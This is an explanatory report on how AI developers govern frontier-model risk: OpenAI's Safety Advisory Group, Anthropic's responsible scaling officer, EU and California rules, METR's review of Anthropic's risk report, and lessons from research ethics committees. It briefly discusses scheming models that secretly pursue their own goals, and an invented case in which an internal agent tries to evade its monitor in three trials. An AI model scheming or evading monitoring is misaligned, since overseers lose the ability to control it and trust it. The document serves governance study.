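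The SAG fits best in the second line, since it approves threat models and reviews evidence that other staff produce. But it also oversees OpenAI's compliance with the Preparedness Framework, which is partly a third-line task. If the SAG misjudged a release, it would be reviewing its own mistake. Google DeepMind had a similar overlap under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, when the AGI Safety Council could approve a response to a dangerous model and also reviewed how staff carried out the framework.

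The SSC is part of the board, so it sits above all three lines and should receive the auditors' reports. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework describes legal and compliance reviews that check whether staff follow the framework, and outside audits of the company's information security. It does not mention an internal audit team that examines the SAG's decisions and reports to the SSC. Such a team would address the board's main weakness as a backstop by giving directors information that had not passed through leadership.

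Many banks used the three lines model before the 2008 financial crisis and took disastrous risks anyway. Employees in the first line may become less careful if they expect someone else to catch their errors, and auditors may know too little about the technology to recognise a bad judgement. Keeping reviewers strictly separate from developers can also lose a company some of the benefits of insider access. A safety specialist who helps developers design a safeguard may greatly improve it, but someone else should then decide whether it is good enough.

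### What the law and the White House accord require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring this kind of structure. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, asks signatories to assign four responsibilities: overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the whole system works. The last three closely match the three lines, and the first belongs to the board.

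A signatory can satisfy this part of the code by giving oversight to a committee of its board or to one or more suitable independent bodies, such as councils. It should also put support and monitoring under at least one executive who is not responsible for research or product development. The code does not call for a cross-functional committee of employees like the SAG.

OpenAI has given the oversight role in Europe to the board of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. Directors of a subsidiary can have their own legal responsibilities, but the parent company normally appoints them, so this adds little independence from the parent's executives. OpenAI also presents both the Irish board and the SSC with important changes to its Frontier Governance Framework. It has not said which executive is in charge of monitoring. An executive who runs both research and safety, as Mia Glaese reportedly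 does, would not meet the code's condition, though OpenAI could assign monitoring to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives companies more discretion. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. If a company's framework promises a review committee, the law can make that promise binding, though it does not require companies to have one.

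OpenAI has promised little of this kind. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI has designated as its framework under the Californian law, does not clearly commit the company to getting the SAG's advice. The document refers to the Preparedness Framework, but it is unclear whether that reference makes the SAG's full review procedure enforceable. The attorney general has even less to enforce against a developer whose framework names no council.

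The Californian law does more to help employees speak independently of executives. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing severe safety risks who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least every three months. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. The channel gives directors a regular source of information that does not depend on a committee. However, the law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those to whom employees can report with protection.

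| | Legal status | Main demands on internal governance | Does it require a committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign, supports compliance with the AI Act | Separate responsibilities for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | No, but a board committee is one way to comply |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding | Published governance practices, anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation | No |
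| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Not in the commitments reported so far |

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. A safety team belongs mainly to the second line (risk oversight), and an outside auditor can do some of the work of the third (internal audit). The auditors' independence will depend on who chooses them, what they can see and whether they report to executives or directors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could still call for a committee.

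## Committees compared with safety teams and single officers

A safety committee can combine knowledge from different departments, but it needs a safety team to produce its evidence and someone with authority to act on its advice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built reviews around committees, while Anthropic relies more on one officer, who shares the main decisions with the chief executive.

### How the three forms differ

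| | Safety team | Standing committee | Single officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Full working weeks | Hours around each meeting | One person's week, often shared with another job |
| Expertise | Deep in a few subjects | One or two people per subject | What one person knows |
| Access to evidence | Produces it | Reads what others write | Reads what others write |
| Breadth of view | Narrow | Wide, if members share what they know | Depends on whom the officer consults |
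| Personal responsibility | For the quality of the tests | Spread across the members | Falls on a named post |
| Speed | Fast within agreed rules | Slow, because members have to meet | Fast, if the officer is available |
| Survival | Executives can split or merge it | Can continue while departments change | Passes to a successor |

Committee members have other jobs, so they cannot study a case for as long as a team can. METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks in 2026 on a single question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR examined data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. If ten committee members each spent four hours preparing for a meeting, their combined time would be one working week.

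Teams build expertise by doing the same kind of work repeatedly. Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, became head of safety systems in 2024, and worked on both alignment and tests for dangerous abilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). A team can lose much of its experience when someone like Heidecke leaves, as he did in July 2026. A committee spreads its knowledge across more people but may have only one member who understands biology. An officer working alone may have to judge questions in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning.

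The people who run a test also know its weaknesses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys similar to Anthropic's. A committee member who saw only the survey's result might have no reason to doubt it, while someone who had written the questions or tried a similar survey would know what to ask about it.

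A committee's main advantage is its breadth of knowledge. A team that tests a model's knowledge of biology may not know what the sales staff have promised a customer, but a committee can ask its member from sales. However, the hidden-profile experiments show that members often don't mention such facts. An officer can also consult widely. Anthropic promises to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, many more than could take part in a meeting. But people who read a report separately may never learn what the other readers know.

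When a committee approves a dangerous model, each member can say that the others agreed. A single officer has nobody to share the blame with, which is a strong reason to read the evidence carefully but may also make the officer reluctant to admit an earlier mistake. Outsiders can see which post was responsible at Anthropic, but OpenAI has not said who sat on its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) when the group reviewed Astra.

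An officer can halt a training run with one message, while a committee has to wait until enough members are free. Safety teams can act even faster if they have rules to follow, as OpenAI's on-call staff now do when a monitor detects a serious breach. An officer who is ill or on a long flight can't decide anything, so a company that relies on a single officer also needs a deputy.

### OpenAI's changing safety teams

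Executives can end a team by giving its members other work, and OpenAI has done this several times. In May 2024, it disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI that is more capable than people. The business newspaper Calcalist reported that its teams for AGI readiness and mission alignment also ended. In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the mission alignment team's members had moved to other roles (Ropek, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026). The team's former leader became the company's "chief futurist". By mid-August, the chief futurist and the heads of safety and ethics were leaving, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

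The SAG has stayed in OpenAI's published framework since December 2023. A committee can survive this kind of upheaval because its members keep their jobs in other departments, so executives don't have to decide where to put it. Keeping one on paper also takes little effort. It can be hard to tell whether a surviving committee still does the same work, as with Google DeepMind's two councils.

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement for Heidecke. Stan noted that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

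This arrangement could help safety staff learn about new models earlier and get the computing power they need for tests. But it also makes one executive responsible for both advancing research and finding reasons to slow it down. If a promising model needs another month of testing, Glaese has to weigh the delay against the research plan.

### Who prepares the SAG's evidence?

OpenAI shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, according to a Financial Times report that the company disputed in August. Constantin, summarising the report for TNW, wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

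TNW added OpenAI's denial to its article on 18 August and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe much the same division of work, with a separate leader for each of the three risk areas OpenAI tracks. They differ on whether these people still make up a Preparedness team.

These leaders and their staff most likely prepare the evidence that the SAG reads. This is an inference from the reporting lines, because OpenAI has not said who writes the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports. Jain is responsible for the leaders' work and, under the July arrangement, reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen. OpenAI's governance document listed a head of preparedness in May, but the company's August reply to TNW did not mention one.

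Someone also has to look for risks that involve more than one of the three subjects. Suppose a model is just below OpenAI's thresholds for both cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each leader could correctly report that the model had not crossed a threshold. But the model might be able to improve its own tools for attacking computers, and only someone who considered both sets of results together would notice. A single team could do that while planning the tests. With separate leaders, the job may fall to Jain or to the SAG.

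OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can ask for more research, but its members don't carry it out. If OpenAI halved the number of people who test models, the SAG would have the same formal powers but much less evidence on which to base its decisions. A committee's continued existence is therefore weak evidence of the quality of its reviews unless the people who supply its information also stay.

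Astra's release is some evidence that the new arrangement can work. OpenAI first warned about the model roughly a week after the reported break-up and published detailed test results in all three subjects within another four weeks. However, staff may have designed many of those tests before the change, so later releases will be better evidence.

### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic does not appear to have a committee like the SAG that reviews its models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, instead makes a responsible scaling officer answerable for carrying out the policy. The officer's duties include:

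- proposing changes to the policy when necessary;
- approving relevant decisions about developing or deploying models, based on risk assessments;
- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy;
- overseeing how staff implement the policy, and whether they have enough resources;
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken it;
- deciding how to interpret and apply it in unclear cases.

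In October 2024 the post passed from one Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer at the time, so the person approving its models was helping to lead the research behind them.

The officer, like the SAG, depends on teams for evidence. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that covers its released models and some of its more dangerous internal ones. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees check it for weak methods, missing evidence and unclear arguments, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans.

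These two people normally approve the report before it goes to Anthropic's directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the directors. Some decisions need agreement from more people.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|
| Approve an ordinary risk report and the plans that depend on it | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Employees comment first, and the board and trust hear afterwards |
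| Approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks | The board and the trust must also approve | Employees comment first |
| Choose outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | The board gives advice |
| Change the policy | The board | The chief executive and officer propose changes, and the trust gives advice |

The second row covers cases where Anthropic admits that a model is dangerous but argues that releasing it adds little risk because rivals have similar models. A company under pressure might find that argument tempting, but the chief executive and the officer cannot rely heavily on it without the consent of the board and the trust.

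Most other decisions need only two people, and Anthropic does not appear to have explained what happens if they disagree. Because the chief executive is involved, this is less of a single-officer system than the title suggests. A strong chief executive could dominate a cautious officer as easily as a cautious committee.

Anthropic has several ways to check the officer. Employees can report a possible violation anonymously, and the recipients they can choose from include at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets an update on all these reports every three months. In April 2026, the company gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report, according to Anthropic (2026).

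Anthropic has sometimes found its own mistakes. After the policy's first year, it acknowledged completing one set of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others, which might have underestimated its models' abilities. It judged that these failures posed minimal risk. It also described plans for an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes, so it has seen a use for committees in at least one part of its safety work.

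### METR's check on the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August report gave outsiders an unusual chance to compare what two people had approved with some of the evidence behind it. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its own research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

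The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy uses it as a threshold. The company considers AI research dangerously automated if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The policy defines doubling as making two years' normal progress in one.

Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, which on the same baseline would be a gain of 9<sup>1.97</sup>, or about 76 times. A reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" could not have known that the company might be so close to doubling. Brinsa reported that METR suggested "roughly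 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's leaders concluded that the models were below the threshold, which also exempted the company from this requirement. METR reviewed the report anyway, as part of a wider assessment that Anthropic had agreed to.

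The true rate is less certain than METR's headline suggests. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica reported that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

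Anthropic may therefore have been right that the factor was below two. It erred by giving the public a firmer answer than its own analysis supported. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The officer and the chief executive had the information they needed, since METR took its figures for the 1.97 calculation from the private report. A committee reading the same report might have insisted on more careful wording, especially if one member were assigned to compare the public version with the private one. It might also have accepted the sentence. At least 200 employees were due to receive the full report, and there is no public record of anyone questioning the public wording before METR did.

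METR's finding depended on its access to internal Anthropic material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October about another part of the same report, relied only on Anthropic's internal version. The November assessment also drew on company data and interviews. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the October review but removed nothing from it. No outsider has published a similar comparison of the SAG's private conclusions with OpenAI's public statements, so METR's finding does not show that Anthropic's officer performs worse than OpenAI's committee.

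### Pairing a team with a board

A company can combine committees, safety teams and single officers instead of choosing one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues proposed an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to govern the most advanced models used inside AI companies. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Co-author Mikita Balesni later joined OpenAI and signed the dismissed researchers' letter.

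The proposal responds to two dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly automate research with a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals. The model could then gain resources and influence over later models without anyone noticing. The second is that a company whose AI improved very quickly in private might gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

Stix and colleagues looked for lessons in the rules for other hazardous work, particularly with biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. They recommended several layers of protection, so that one could catch problems that another missed. Companies would test models for scheming before using them internally, limit who could use them, and share important information with selected employees and government agencies. The team and the board would supervise deployment decisions and enforce these rules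 through technical monitoring and human review.

A team is better suited to the monitoring, because someone has to watch a model every day. A board is better suited to decisions that affect several departments. Consider an invented company that has just finished an agent for its own researchers:

1. The team runs 200 trials and finds that the agent tried to avoid its monitor in three of them. It recommends limiting access to 50 engineers.
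2. The board asks the security department what those engineers can reach, and learns that ten of them can change the monitor's code. It excludes those ten and approves the other 40 for a month.
3. The team watches the agent and must cut off access if it tries to avoid the monitor again.
4. At the end of the month, the board reads the records and decides whether to extend the approval.

The team contributes continuous attention and technical skill, while the board adds a fact from another department and sets a limit the team can enforce. The company could add a responsible officer to decide urgent questions between meetings and make sure the team carries out the board's conditions.

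This design would cover decisions that a pre-launch review can miss. OpenAI has some of the same parts, including monitors, on-call staff and the SAG, but its 2025 framework does not clearly require the SAG to review every internal research model. No developer appears to have adopted the two bodies under the names Stix and colleagues proposed.

The board would still depend on the team's account of its tests. If both reported to an executive who wanted to use the agent quickly, the team might describe the three attempts as a minor fault, and the board might never ask about them. The company could reduce this risk by letting the board read the raw records or request a second test from outside the team. The argument for having both a board and a team is based on their different strengths and on experience in other industries, not on trials at AI companies.

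### What research ethics committees show

Research ethics committees have been doing this kind of review for much longer. In the United States, where most people call them institutional review boards, they examine many studies involving people before the research begins. Each board must have at least five members, including one whose main interests are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. Members usually have other jobs and judge researchers' plans, much as the SAG judges reports by OpenAI's staff.

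Researchers can test how consistent these committees are by sending the same proposal to several of them. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes a case where this happened almost by accident. The researchers needed approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and they had designed the study to qualify for a quick form of review.

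| Committee's response to the same study | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| Exempted it from review | 1 |
| Granted a quick review | 10 |
| Required a full review | 31 |
| Rejected it as too risky | 1 |

The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two of those sites insisted. A committee can therefore do harm while following its procedures, even when its members want to protect people.

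Part of this variation may have come from differences between the clinics. *Consistency in Decision Making by Research Ethics Committees* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) reports a more controlled comparison, in which three British committees in the same region independently reviewed the same 18 applications. Their decisions were consistent on 11 of them. Their agreement scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though the sample was too small to give a precise figure.

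Larger literature reviews found little evidence about the boards' results. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covered 43 studies of American institutional review boards (IRBs). These studies described the boards' members, procedures and costs, and often found that boards handled the same research proposal differently. None measured how well the boards protected participants.

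*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness of Research Ethics Review* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) drew on a wider search and included 198 articles, most of them from North America and Europe. Many of the studies measured how committees were organised or how long they took. None was a controlled trial of a review procedure, and none used an explicit theory of what makes a review good or effective.

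Ethics committees may be useful despite this gap. Serious injuries are rare in most research, and because rules require review, few comparable studies go without it. If review halved the rate of serious harm from 2 in 10,000 participants to 1 in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard. Committees may also prevent harm by discouraging researchers from proposing dangerous studies, which a count of rejected proposals would not show.

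AI safety committees are even harder to evaluate by their results. A large developer releases only a few frontier models a year, and a catastrophe from any one of them may be unlikely with or without a review. Each company also has its own committee and keeps most of its evidence private, so nobody can tell whether another committee would have decided differently about Astra.

Outsiders therefore tend to judge these committees by their procedures, such as whether they meet before a release and record their reasons. Outsiders can learn from a failure of procedure, because a committee that never sees a model cannot prevent its release, but they learn much less from good procedures. The yearly outside review that Anthropic promises under its policy has the same limit, because it checks whether the company followed its main procedures and does not judge the results.

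A company could test its committee's judgement more directly by giving two separate panels the same evidence about an old model and comparing their decisions, as Angell and colleagues did with research proposals. It could also plant known flaws in practice reports, such as a monitor that stops after two hours, and see whether the committee finds them. If the committee missed most of them, the company would have good reason to change the committee's membership or methods. Finding them would be weaker evidence of good judgement, because the people who plant the flaws can include only the kinds of failure they have already imagined.
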